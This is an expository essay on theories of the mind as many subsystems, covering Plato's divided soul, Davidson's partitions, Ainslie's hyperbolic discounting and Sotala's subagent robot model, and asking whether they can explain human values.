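# Models of the mind as many subsystems, and whether they can explain human values

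## What counts as a part of the mind, a need and a value?

Several traditions in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience treat the mind as a collection of subsystems rather than a single decision-maker. A subsystem is a part of the mind or brain with its own inputs, its own task and some influence on behaviour. These theories are meant to explain how one person can want incompatible things or act against their own judgment. A more ambitious proposal adds that the subsystems exist to meet needs, such as those for food, safety and company, and that human values develop from the process of meeting them. If the proposal is right, a person's loyalty to an old friend developed from a basic need comparable to hunger.

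These theories rely on words that people use loosely in everyday speech. Suppose Anna has slept badly all week. On Friday evening, her friends are meeting at a café across town while she lies on her sofa. She says that part of her wants to stay where she is and part of her wants to go.

### Three meanings of "part of me"

Anna may mean only that she has several motives. She would like to rest and to see her friends, and she cannot do both. Nobody disputes that people have conflicting motives, but very little follows from this about how minds work, because a single system weighing up the evening would also find reasons to stay on the sofa and reasons to go to the café.

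A bolder claim is that several mechanisms produce the motives. Perhaps one subsystem tracks how tired Anna is, another tracks how long she has gone without company, and each influences her behaviour without access to the other's information. Evidence could support this claim or count against it. A drug or an injury that removed Anna's desire to rest on the sofa but didn't affect her desire to go to the café would support it. Separate mechanisms can still be very simple, like a thermostat and a smoke alarm in the same house, neither of which has beliefs about the other.

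The boldest claim is that Anna contains several subagents, which are subsystems with their own beliefs and goals. If the part that favours the sofa is a subagent, it has beliefs about the world (the café will be loud, tomorrow will be miserable) and should try new means when the old ones fail, for instance by giving Anna a reason why nobody will miss her. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has developed one of the fuller models of the mind as a set of subagents, allows a more modest reading of "subagent". The parts may be different sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. Anna would then look at the evening first with the beliefs that go with exhaustion and then with the beliefs that go with friendship.

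A single mechanism could produce two different motives, and even if two mechanisms produce them, those mechanisms need not be separate agents.

### Needs and drives

A need is a condition whose lack harms or disturbs a creature, whether or not the creature wants the remedy. Philosophers have argued over whether harm belongs in the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes. Brian Barry held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", as when Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, and that the only interesting question is whether Y matters. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, for example, but no one has any reason to give him one. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, meaning that the word "need" already specifies the purpose, which is to avoid harm. Anna needs bus fare only if she is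 going out, but she needs sleep whatever her plans are.

*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) defines the categorical idea of need more exactly. On this analysis, a person needs something when the expected quality of their life depends on it counterfactually, as judged by comparing how their life would go with it and without it. Theories that trace values back to needs refer to needs of this weightier kind.

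People want many things they do not need, and small children often do not want the food they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a standing need from a present one. Everyone has a standing need for sleep, but only someone short of sleep has a present need for a bed, as Anna does. If she has seen nobody for three weeks, she may also have a present need for company, and she may not have noticed it.

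She does notice a drive, an internal signal that grows as a need goes unmet and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. Sleepiness is an example. A strong coffee will suppress it for some hours without reducing the need for sleep.

Drives affect behaviour less directly than they seem to. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let one group eat its fill and kept the other hungry. While the lever delivered nothing, both groups pressed it equally often. Once it delivered food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. Rigoli's explanation is that these rats had only ever eaten the food while hungry, so they kept treating it as worth having until they tasted it on a full stomach. The fall in hunger changed what they sought only after they learned that food is worth little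 to a full rat, so any theory that derives values from needs has to explain what learning contributes.

### Desires and preferences

A desire is a state of mind with characteristic effects on action, feeling and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) opens with the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps returning to the idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential (the most common answer is the disposition to act), but most everyday desires have all three. A person can also have a desire without acting on it. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast may still be thinking longingly of bed, and Anna's desire for the sofa can last all the way to the café.

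Desires, unlike needs, depend on how a person pictures things. Suppose Anna needs sleep but desires the sofa. If she spends the evening there on her phone, she will have what she desired but still need sleep.

Some desires are intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Others are instrumental. Anna wants to catch the 19:40 bus only to reach the café, and wouldn't care about it if the café were next door. A less familiar kind is what philosophers call a realizer desire. Suppose Anna wants to turn up tonight because she wants to be a loyal friend. Turning up is part of being a loyal friend, not a means to becoming one. The distinction matters when separating a person's deepest aims from their tactics, because a realizer desire looks like a tactic, but acting on it is part of achieving the aim.

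The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a desire can have a single object. Anna may long for both evenings, or dread both, and still prefer the café. A preference is subjective because it belongs to somebody, whereas the statement that X is better than Y need not be about anyone's wishes.

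Economists and decision theorists can derive a great deal from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, they determine a numerical scale, called a utility function, of how much the person prefers each thing to the others. The method doesn't require knowing why the person has those preferences, which makes it convenient for predicting purchases but less useful for explaining Anna's behavior. She might prefer to go out because she loves her friends or because she is afraid of what they will say about her if she stays at home, and her preference would be the same in either case.

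### Reward and the value function

Neuroscientists often define reward by its effects. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as objects or events that attract approach, produce learning, count as good outcomes of choices and bring pleasure. Money and beauty qualify, as does food. These effects can occur separately, so *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* treats "reward" as shorthand for three connected functions: pleasure, learning and motivation. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, draws on Kent Berridge's finding that some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. If Anna reaches for her phone for the tenth time in an hour without enjoying it, she is wanting without liking.

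Reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can discover by trial and error what to do, uses a narrower notion, reward. Reward is a number that the learner receives at each step, and the task is to collect as much of it as possible over time. In Rigoli's illustration, the sight of the fridge earns zero and the chocolate inside it earns ten, which makes the chocolate an end and the fridge only a means to it.

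Opening the fridge is nonetheless a good idea, and the value function captures this. A value function is the learner's estimate of how much future reward follows from a given state. In its usual form,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the present state, r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, given how the learner tends to behave. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

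Suppose the sofa gives Anna 3 units of reward at once and nothing afterwards, while the bus ride gives her −1 and the café then gives her 6. With γ at 0.9, going out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, so Anna chooses the café. With γ at 0.5, it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, so she chooses the sofa, although no reward has changed. The estimate also comes from past experience and can become outdated. If the friend who made those Fridays fun has moved abroad, Anna may need several dull evenings before her estimate is accurate again.

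A learner's value function may have nothing in common with human values except the word. It assigns a number to every state the learner can recognise, including states that nobody cherishes, such as being at a bus stop.

### Values, and two questions about them

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake. On the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, caring about a person involves being ready to act for their welfare, paying attention to how they are doing, fearing for them when they are in danger and feeling relieved when the danger passes. Anna cares about her friends in this way. She still cares about them on an evening when she has no desire to see anyone, and she would still care if she discovered that they no longer cheered her up. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing friendship also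 requires Anna to believe that it is good.

The explanatory question is what produced this value. The answer might include an inherited need for company, twenty years of good evenings and her parents' example, and the evidence for it comes from psychology and brain science. The normative question is whether friendship is worth valuing. The chapter *Values and Value Systems* (2012) makes the same distinction between valuing a thing and the thing's being an appropriate or worthy object of valuing.

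Explaining how someone came to hold a value does not show whether it is worth holding, or vice versa, without further argument. A complete causal history of a man's devotion to revenge leaves open whether revenge deserves that devotion. A person can also be quite sure that kindness is worth valuing without knowing how they came to value it.

The word "need" makes it easy to confuse questions of fact with questions of value. If John has a migraine, it seems to be a plain matter of fact whether he needs a painkiller, yet the fact that he needs one seems to give anyone carrying painkillers a reason to offer him one. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes needs as a bridge between "is" and "ought". Moral philosophers have long disputed how far facts about needs can support claims about what people ought to do, so a theory of where values come from cannot simply assume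 that they do.

### What an account of values should achieve

Sotala's *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) lists eight requirements for an account of what a single individual values. The first is that the account should be useful for designing machines that could learn a person's values, which was Sotala's purpose in drawing up the list. Four more would suit almost any scientific theory of the mind. The account should be psychologically realistic, testable, compatible with neighbouring fields, and functional, which means it should show how values drive behaviour in enough detail for someone to simulate it. The other three concern values in particular. The account should cover inner conflict and desires about one's own desires, allow values to change and help to predict the change, and show how existing values extend to situations nobody foresaw. Sotala's 2016 paper revised the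 list, dropping the functional requirement and adding that the account must fit unusual people as well as typical ones.

Sotala criticised equating a person's values with a utility function. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and a single ranking of outcomes has no obvious place for the second desire. He also cites a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the treats from the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, despite understanding the rule. Judging by their behaviour alone, one would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children would have rejected this description, though he admits that the researchers did not report how the children reacted.

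His best example comes from the law. American law once gave landowners all the space above their land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The compromise seems sensible because landowners lost almost nothing they had cared about in owning land, and everyone gained the possibility of flight. But to see this, we have to know why people value owning land, not just that they prefer unlimited ownership to limited ownership.

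A defender of utility functions could fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a utility function can take Anna's own condition into account, ranking the sofa higher when she is tired. A complicated enough function could reproduce every choice she ever makes. But it would only describe her choices, and the landowner case calls for an explanation.

A structured account of values describes which values depend on others and why values conflict. Suppose Anna's friends move their evening at the café from Fridays to Sundays. If she values Fridays there only for the company, they will lose their appeal. If she has come to love the café itself over the years, she may keep going alone. Sotala draws the same contrast between things that keep their appeal after the original source of reward has gone and things that lose it. Conflicts between values also have different causes. Rest and friendship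 compete for Anna's Friday because both take time, so better scheduling would resolve the conflict. But if a friend asked her to lie for him, loyalty and honesty would conflict however she arranged her time. A ranking of options records both conflicts in the same way, as one option placed above another.

None of the eight requirements concerns whether a person's values are worth having, so an account of the values of the man devoted to revenge could satisfy them all. The list is a demanding standard for answers to the explanatory question. When Sotala scored his own 2016 proposal against the revised list, he conceded that it was still too vague to yield new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. He suggested that fixing the second fault might require adding separate mental modules, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term reward.

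## Why suppose that one mind holds several sets of goals?

Sotala suspected that a model of values might need separate modules to explain why people act against their higher-order desires. Philosophers have argued on similar grounds since antiquity that the mind has parts. Some argue from conflict between desires, and others from irrational action. A more recent argument is based on the way preferences change as a temptation comes closer.

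### Plato's divided soul

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates asks whether people learn, get angry and desire food with the same thing, or with a different part of themselves for each. He answers that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time. If a soul seems to do so, it must be more than one thing.

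Socrates first deals with some apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while waving his hands is both at rest and in motion, but only because one part of him rests while another moves. A top spinning on one spot is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. Socrates then adopts the principle as a hypothesis, without claiming to have answered every exception, and agrees that if it fails, everything he builds on it fails too.

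His next premise is that wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling and pushing. Much of the argument also rests on his claim that thirst in itself is a desire for drink, and not for hot drink, cold drink or good drink. If thirst were a desire for good drink, a thirsty man who turned down foul water would not be opposing his thirst, because he was never thirsty for foul water. But if thirst is simply for drink, refusing to drink opposes it directly.

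Thirsty people do sometimes refuse to drink. Plato has Socrates say that something in them urges them to drink and something else holds them back, and that by the principle these cannot be the same thing. The urge comes from the condition of the body and the refusal from reasoning, so Socrates concludes that the soul has at least an appetitive part and a reasoning part. *Plato's Tripartite Theory of Motivation* (2010) points out that Socrates never explains why they refuse, but a patient whose surgeon has forbidden water before an operation would fit.

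Socrates argues that anger is separate from the appetites by telling the story of Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from the port when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted, and he covered his head for a while before running up to the bodies and saying to his eyes, "take your fill of the fine spectacle". His anger opposed his desire, so Socrates assigns it to a third part, whose name is usually translated as "spirit". Socrates also distinguishes spirit from reason. His companion Glaucon observes that small children are full of rage long before they can reason, and Socrates adds that the same can be seen in animals.

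The children and animals are better evidence than the thirsty man because they have anger without reasoning. Similarly, a drug might remove Anna's desire for the sofa but leave her desire for the café.

In Plato's *Republic*, each part of the soul has its own lasting goals. Reason loves learning. Appetite wants food, drink and sex, and Plato calls it insatiable for money. Spirit gets angry at apparent injustice and, according to Book IX, loves victory and honour. In a just person, reason rules on behalf of the whole soul, with spirit as its ally. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads this harmony as what makes an action the person's own.

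It is less clear why Plato stops at three parts. According to a 2008 review of Hendrik Lorenz's *The Brute Within*, Lorenz interprets Plato in a way that lets the principle of opposites and the examples of conflict show that reason, spirit and appetite have no further parts. But that requires that nobody ever desires and rejects the same thing through appetite alone, and a smoker who craves a cigarette while feeling sick at the thought of it looks like a counterexample. Much of the case for three parts comes from Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. Socrates has already divided his ideal city into money-makers, soldiers and rulers, and he holds that a city can only get its character from its citizens, so he expects to find three corresponding parts in each citizen. Without this comparison, Plato's examples show only that there are at least three parts.

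A more serious objection is that conflicting desires can belong to the same owner. The principle rules out opposites only in the same respect. The patient is drawn to the water because his throat is dry and averse to it because of the surgeon's warning, and these look like two respects. Socrates treated the spinning top the same way. One top can be at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference, even though the two can't be separated and move independently.

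The American philosopher Donald Davidson gives a further reason to doubt that conflict divides the mind in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982; reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004). Someone who has promised to be in Addis Ababa and in Bora Bora on the same day has a strong reason to go to each place. He isn't contradicting himself, and his situation is too familiar to need a special theory. To decide between the promises he has to consider them together, which Davidson takes to mean that both are already in the same division of his mind. On that view, a conflict that ends in a considered decision is, if anything, evidence that the mind is unified.

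Part of Plato's argument still holds. The patient is just as thirsty after the surgeon's warning has completely changed his judgment. This suggests that separate processes produce the two motives, and that the one producing thirst has no access to the information in the warning. That would be enough to show that there are two subsystems, but not two subagents. Some scholars think Plato meant that the parts of the soul literally have their own desires and beliefs, while others think he meant that they are aspects of a single person. Brown argues in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that for Plato the soul, like many other things, is both many and one.

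### Davidson's partitioned mind

Leontius struggled with himself, then gave in and looked. If he still thought it better not to look, this was akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Aristotle reported that Socrates thought akrasia impossible but did not say the same of Plato, and *Agency in Plato's Republic* treats this silence as some evidence that Plato disagreed with Socrates.

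Davidson believes that akrasia happens and that, unlike ordinary conflict, it requires a divided mind. He takes his main example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. This is strange, but each step has an ordinary explanation in terms of a desire and a belief. The man wanted to protect other walkers and believed that moving the branch would do so. Such an explanation works only if the desire and belief made the action reasonable from his point of view and also caused it.

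Davidson then changes the story so that the man, on the tram, weighs everything up and judges that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but goes back anyway. He still has a reason for going, so he acts intentionally. He also doesn't contradict himself by judging one course better overall while wanting to take another. He is irrational because his action violates a general principle he accepts, that he ought to do whatever he judges best all things considered.

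His desire to move the branch therefore affects him twice. It first counts as a reason for going back, though he judges the reasons against to be stronger. It then makes him ignore his principle, even though wanting to move a branch is no reason to think that the principle is wrong. The desire is then a mental cause of something for which it is not a reason. The same thing happens in wishful thinking, as when a young man who longs to have shapely calves comes to believe that he has them. His longing causes the belief but isn't evidence for it.

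Causes of this kind are hard to make sense of. If Davidson described the desire only as an event in the brain, he could explain why the man went back but not why going back was irrational, because a brain event is no more irrational than a blow to the head. But desires explain actions by supplying reasons for them, so if he described it as a desire, his explanation would make the action rational.

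Davidson's solution starts from a case involving two people. Someone who wants you to come into their garden grows a beautiful flower there. You see the flower, want a closer look and walk in. The gardener's desire caused yours, but it was not your reason for going in, and you may not even have known about it. One person's mental states often cause another's in this way, without being reasons for them. Davidson proposes that a single mind contains partly independent structures that can affect one another in the same way. In the man on the tram, one structure holds the judgment that it would be better to stay on, along with the beliefs and attitudes that support it. Another structure, with its own supporting beliefs and desires, prompts him to go back.

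These divisions need very little agency. Each must be more consistent than the whole mind, and its contents must be able to combine as beliefs and desires do when they produce an action. Davidson says a division does not need a little agent inside it, which avoids a regress where every inner agent needs further agents to explain its own lapses. Nothing in a division has to be unconscious, since the man on the tram may know exactly what he is doing and why it is foolish. Davidson compares the divisions to overlapping territories, so the belief that the branch is dangerous could belong to both. He takes no position on how many divisions there are, how they arise or how long they last.

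Davidson's partitions are in tension with his view that nobody can attribute beliefs to a person one at a time. To credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting, an interpreter must suppose that the person knows a good deal about water, cold and solidity, and must find most of the person's beliefs consistent. Partitions, however, are meant to allow inconsistency. Ota (2005), in *How Can Irrational Beliefs Be Explained?* (in Japanese), concludes that the partitioned mind conflicts with this holism and that motivated irrationality explains irrational beliefs more simply. Davidson admits the tension but thinks it a matter of degree, since an interpreter can make sense of local lapses in someone who is otherwise coherent. That seems a fair answer for the man in the park, who is sensible about nearly everything else, but it would be less convincing for a mind with many deep divisions.

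A second difficulty is that the argument may not show that partitions are necessary. The flower example shows that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it when the two are in different minds, but the same might happen within a single undivided mind. Davidson mentions a person who hums a tune to remember a name. The tune brings back the name without being a reason for it, yet nobody is irrational, and it would be odd to suppose that the tune and the name were in different compartments. Perhaps a wish can produce a belief in the same way.

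Davidson could reply that a boundary is a place where one mental event causes another without giving a reason for it, since he defines the edges of a division by the breakdown of reasons. But then it follows almost from the definition that irrational people have divided minds, and humming a tune would create a boundary too. The partition redescribes what has gone wrong in the man's thinking but doesn't predict what he will do next or what a brain scan would find. Davidson acknowledges that it also leaves open how the division developed and how it accounts for the action taken.

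### Ainslie's interests

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, starts from experiments on choice instead. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021) he describes choice as a competition among internal interests, each of which depends on the reward it can expect. An interest, in this sense, is a lasting tendency to seek a particular reward, such as whiskey or a productive evening. It survives by winning that reward often enough. His main evidence concerns how people and animals value rewards that they have to wait for, which many experiments have found to follow a hyperbolic curve:

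V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, A is its value on arrival, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures impatience.

Suppose Anna can take Friday evening off, which is worth 50 units to her when it comes, or work that evening and have all of Monday free, which is worth 100. If k is 1 per day, the two options change in value as Friday approaches.

| Day | Friday evening off | Monday off |
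|---|---|---|
| Sunday, five days before | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Wednesday, two days before | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Thursday, one day before | 25 | 20 |
| Friday | 50 | 25 |

On Sunday Anna plans to work on Friday evening. By Wednesday she is indifferent, and on Friday she takes the evening off, although she has learned nothing new about either option. Exponential discounting, which applies the discount factor γ once for each day of delay, never produces this reversal. Monday would always be worth 2γ³ times as much as Friday evening, so whichever she preferred on Sunday she would still prefer on Friday. Ainslie (2003) observes in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* that every other discount curve sometimes predicts a reversal of preference.

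Ainslie illustrates the effect by asking a room full of people to choose between a $100 cheque they can cash now and a $200 cheque they can cash in three years. According to Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, more than half usually take the $100. When Ainslie delays both cheques by six years, almost everyone takes the $200. The formula predicts the second choice for any value of k, however impatient the person is, because the larger cheque is always worth more once the smaller one is at least three years away.

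The evidence is more mixed for adults than for animals and children. Ainslie reports that in studies of individual differences in financial choice, about half of the adult subjects fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. He says these people presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. That may be true, but these studies can't distinguish adults who learned to compensate from those who never needed to, so his explanation depends on the evidence from childhood.

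Other researchers explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of reward. "Hot" rewards depend on emotion or appetite and lose value quickly with delay, while "cool" rewards lose value slowly. Ainslie accepts that arousal matters in some cases. Sexual arousal, for instance, makes people more impatient even about money. But people also put off dull paperwork, and their preferences between sums of money can reverse at delays of several months, when strong feeling is unlikely to be the cause.

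If preferences reverse so easily, it is puzzling that anyone sticks to a plan. Some people bind themselves in advance, like the spendthrift who hands over his wallet before going into a shop. Even pigeons will make choices that remove a later temptation. Ainslie is more interested in how people resist a temptation in front of them, and he thinks they do it by treating today's choice as a precedent.

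If Anna faced the same choice every day for thirty days and considered only today's, she would take the smaller reward, because its present value is 50 and the larger one's is 25. But if she regards today's choice as settling all thirty, the larger rewards have a combined present value of about 226 and the smaller ones about 200, because most of the choices are far enough away that she prefers the larger reward. Bundling choices would not help someone who discounted exponentially, since the ratio between the two rewards' present values would be the same on every day.

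A third plan looks even better to Anna. If she takes the smaller reward today and the larger one on each of the other twenty-nine days, the total is about 251. This is the familiar thought of giving in "just this once". A prediction about herself keeps her from acting on it. If she gives in today, she has evidence that she will give in tomorrow, and a lapse that leads to twenty-nine more is worth only 200. Assuming that holding out today would guarantee holding out on the remaining days, giving in is the better choice only if she thinks she is more likely than not to return to her rule.

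Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but everyone does worse if cheating becomes the pattern. The players are Anna on successive days. Tuesday's Anna cannot punish Monday's, but she can take Monday's lapse as a sign that the rule has failed and stop keeping it herself. The bargain also explains why people look for good excuses. A drink on one's birthday sets no precedent for an ordinary Tuesday, so it does little damage to the rule. Ainslie equates will with this bargaining and distinguishes it from suppression, which means keeping one's attention off the temptation. Bargaining is like a legislator saving an unpopular measure by attaching it to a larger and more popular bill, while suppression is like refusing to let the other side speak.

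The philosopher Michael Bratman has doubted whether a precedent can give Anna a reason to abstain. As Scott-Kakures presents the worry, her abstaining today may be evidence that she will abstain tomorrow, but it is not obviously a reason to do so. Predicting one's own behaviour is different from deliberating about it. The objection counts against Ainslie's account more as a theory of rational choice than as a theory of motivation, because a prediction can change what Anna believes is at stake, and so change what she does, whether or not it justifies her action.

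The same formula, with the same k, produced every number in the table, so a single evaluator could make both Sunday's choice and Friday's. The calculation therefore doesn't show that Anna contains a patient self and an impatient one. The "selves" that bargain are one person at different times, and they must share the ability to remember past choices and predict future ones. Ainslie similarly says in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that the process requires neither a separately motivated faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. The hot-and-cool theory would better support the idea of two systems, but he thinks it is too narrow.

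Ainslie's subject also differs from Davidson's. Hyperbolic discounting explains why a person wants one thing in the morning and another at noon, but the man on the tram has both attitudes at the same moment, judging that he should stay where he is even as he gets up to leave. Peijnenburg, in *Shaping your past selves*, a commentary on Ainslie's work, calls akrasia that unfolds over time "broad" or "apparent" akrasia. Ainslie suggests that the simultaneous judgment is a move in the bargaining, a weak personal rule that the person experiences as a belief about what is better. Scott-Kakures finds this remarkable but wants to hear more. That is reasonable, since a person can surely believe that an option is better without making any rule about it.

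An interest is a recurring goal that the same evaluator may rank first on Friday and second on Sunday. Davidson's argument supports a looser kind of part, a cluster of attitudes that make sense together and can affect other attitudes without being reasons for them. Plato's evidence most strongly suggests separate machinery, because people can stay thirsty after deciding not to drink, and children get angry before they can reason. But processes as simple as a thermostat's could explain both facts, and none of the three arguments requires a part to have beliefs about the other parts or to plan against them.

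## How could many subsystems produce one person's behaviour?

Anna cannot be on the sofa and in the café at once. If several subsystems influence her, something has to determine which one controls her movements, and do it well enough that she mostly stays fed and safe. Kaj Sotala tried to explain how this happens in a series of essays he began posting in 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The series is the most complete recent attempt to combine neuroscience, psychotherapy and theories of agency in one model.

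In *Sequence introduction* (2019), Sotala describes the idea that a person is a single agent with beliefs and goals as a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that hides a system's details and fails when those details matter. He set out to describe the details that the single-agent idea hides.

### A robot that must avoid catastrophes

Sotala begins *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) with an imaginary robot that learns by trial and error. Outside a simulation this is dangerous, because some errors destroy the robot. The robot might also narrowly escape a disaster, forget about it and do the same thing again.

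He takes a remedy for the forgetting from a 2016 paper by Lipton and colleagues. The robot permanently stores danger states, which are situations that have led to a catastrophe but are not catastrophes themselves. If burning a finger on a stove is the catastrophe, reaching towards the stove is a danger state. The robot uses the stored states to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to lead to a catastrophe. The fear model has to generalise from one stove to others, but not so far that the robot avoids every kitchen.

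Lipton's method requires someone to label catastrophes in advance. Sotala instead gives the robot sensors for physical damage and low battery. When their signals cross a threshold, the robot stops its other tasks to escape, then saves a memory of the situation and of what came before it. Later it replays the memory to train the fear model, which from then on reacts to imagined situations as well as real ones. Sotala compares this to the experiment on Little Albert, a baby who heard a frightening noise each time he saw a rat and came to fear furry things in general.

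A fear model goes off only when danger is already close. In Sotala's story, activists who blame robots for unemployment attack them in the street. The robot can learn to fear the activists' placards, but by the time it sees one, it may be too late to run. Sotala therefore adds managers, which learn which kinds of situation set off the fear model and block actions that lead there, such as walking past the activists' headquarters. The idea comes from Saunders and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a separate "blocker" to predict which of a learner's actions a human overseer would forbid. Sotala also adds firefighters, which start once the fear model has gone off and try to end the emergency.

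The robot has two more subsystems. A default planner searches for the action with the highest expected reward, and a narrator records the robot's actions as if a single agent had taken them.

### Votes in a shared workspace

These subsystems affect one another through what neuroscientists call a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel, and a network with limited capacity makes a little of their output available to all of them. A person is conscious of roughly what is in the workspace at that moment. If a glass breaks in the kitchen while Anna is reading, the sound replaces the sentence in her workspace. Sotala relies mainly on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014).

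In the robot, each subsystem submits items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to cook breakfast. Sotala calls this voting. At each step, one item enters at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps. The fear model gets more votes the more strongly the situation activates it, while the planner has only a few.

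Suppose an intention must hold the workspace for three steps in a row, and the intention to cook breakfast has 6 of the 10 votes. Its chance of lasting through any three steps is 0.6³, or about 22%. If a manager adds 10 votes for something else, the intention has 6 votes out of 20 and its chance falls to 0.3³, or less than 3%. Votes for any other intention would have the same effect, so the manager can make breakfast less likely without opposing it.

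In Sotala's model, the subsystems have access to what is in the workspace but not to one another, so any alliances they form arise without an agreement. For example, a manager that prevents burns may learn that the robot pokes the stove out of curiosity less often when it is busy cooking, and so start voting for the planner's intention to make dinner. The narrator has no access to the manager either, so if the manager keeps drawing the robot's attention away from a project, the narrator can record only that the robot is forgetful or has lost interest.

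The design also has a serious flaw, because managers and firefighters learn to keep the fear model quiet even when that doesn't keep the robot safe. Just thinking about the activists' headquarters may set off the fear model, so a manager may block the thought, and then the robot cannot plan for the danger. Sotala treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. At worst, the robot gets stuck in a cycle where it flees the stove, distracts itself with pictures, becomes afraid of achieving nothing, looks at more pictures to suppress that fear, and finally rushes back to the stove.

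### Managers, firefighters and exiles

Sotala took the names of these roles from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz. The therapy's central claim is that people have parts, which they can talk to and experience as something like separate personalities. Some of these parts take on extreme roles.

| Role | In the robot | In someone hurt by a romantic rejection |
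|---|---|---|
| Exile | The stored memory of a catastrophe, which also sets off fear | Holds the memory and its pain |
| Manager | Blocks actions that would set off the fear | Stops the person from asking anyone out |
| Firefighter | Acts once the fear has started | Gets the person drunk after a new rejection |

Managers and firefighters together are called protectors, because both act to prevent the return of something that was once unbearable.

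Sotala thinks exiles exist because the mind isolates painful memories to make sure it doesn't forget them. The therapy's practitioners hold that exiles split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. He finds this implausible, since a painful event is only information to a brain, and evolution had no reason to build minds that information could break. His account would also explain why so many protectors date from childhood. Children can cope with less than adults, so it makes sense for them to avoid more situations, and they can keep avoiding the same ones long after they grow up.

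He was most sceptical of the therapy's claim that everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate "Self" beneath the parts. He came to think that the Self is real, but that it is the whole system's behaviour when no subsystem has a disproportionate share of the votes, not another part.

The robot shows that fairly ordinary learning mechanisms could produce something like these roles. Sotala already knew the therapy when he designed the robot, so it is not independent evidence that people have these roles. He describes the story as deliberately simplified and does not claim that human brains match it in detail.

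### Bids and the basal ganglia

Sotala's later essay, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), describes a mechanism that neuroscientists have proposed for real brains, in which subsystems send bids to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Each bid indicates how strongly a subsystem supports or opposes an action.

The proposal goes back to *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999), which describes an animal that can feed, drink or flee, but needs the same muscles for all three. Hunger and nearby food make feeding more urgent, but even a weak sign of a predator should interrupt a meal. A good selector would quickly choose the system with even a slight lead, and stop the losing systems from interfering with the winner's movements. It would also give extra support to whichever system is currently winning. Otherwise, if a few mouthfuls made the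 animal slightly less hungry than thirsty, and a few sips reversed this, it might spend the day walking between the food and the water. The selector also needs a common currency, a single scale on which it can compare needs as different as hunger and fear.

Redgrave and colleagues favour a central selector partly because it saves wiring. If each of n systems has to inhibit all the others directly, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections, whereas a central selector needs only 2n, one in and one out for each system. With 100 systems, that is 9,900 connections against 200. A central selector would therefore be efficient, but that doesn't show that the brain has one. They also found that the anatomy of the basal ganglia suits this role.

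Sotala gives the example of a woman eating in Jurassic Park. At first, her basal ganglia inhibit the system that responds to threats, so she doesn't leap from her chair for no reason. When two velociraptors come in through the window, that system's bid becomes much stronger. The basal ganglia then stop inhibiting it and start inhibiting eating instead, so she runs.

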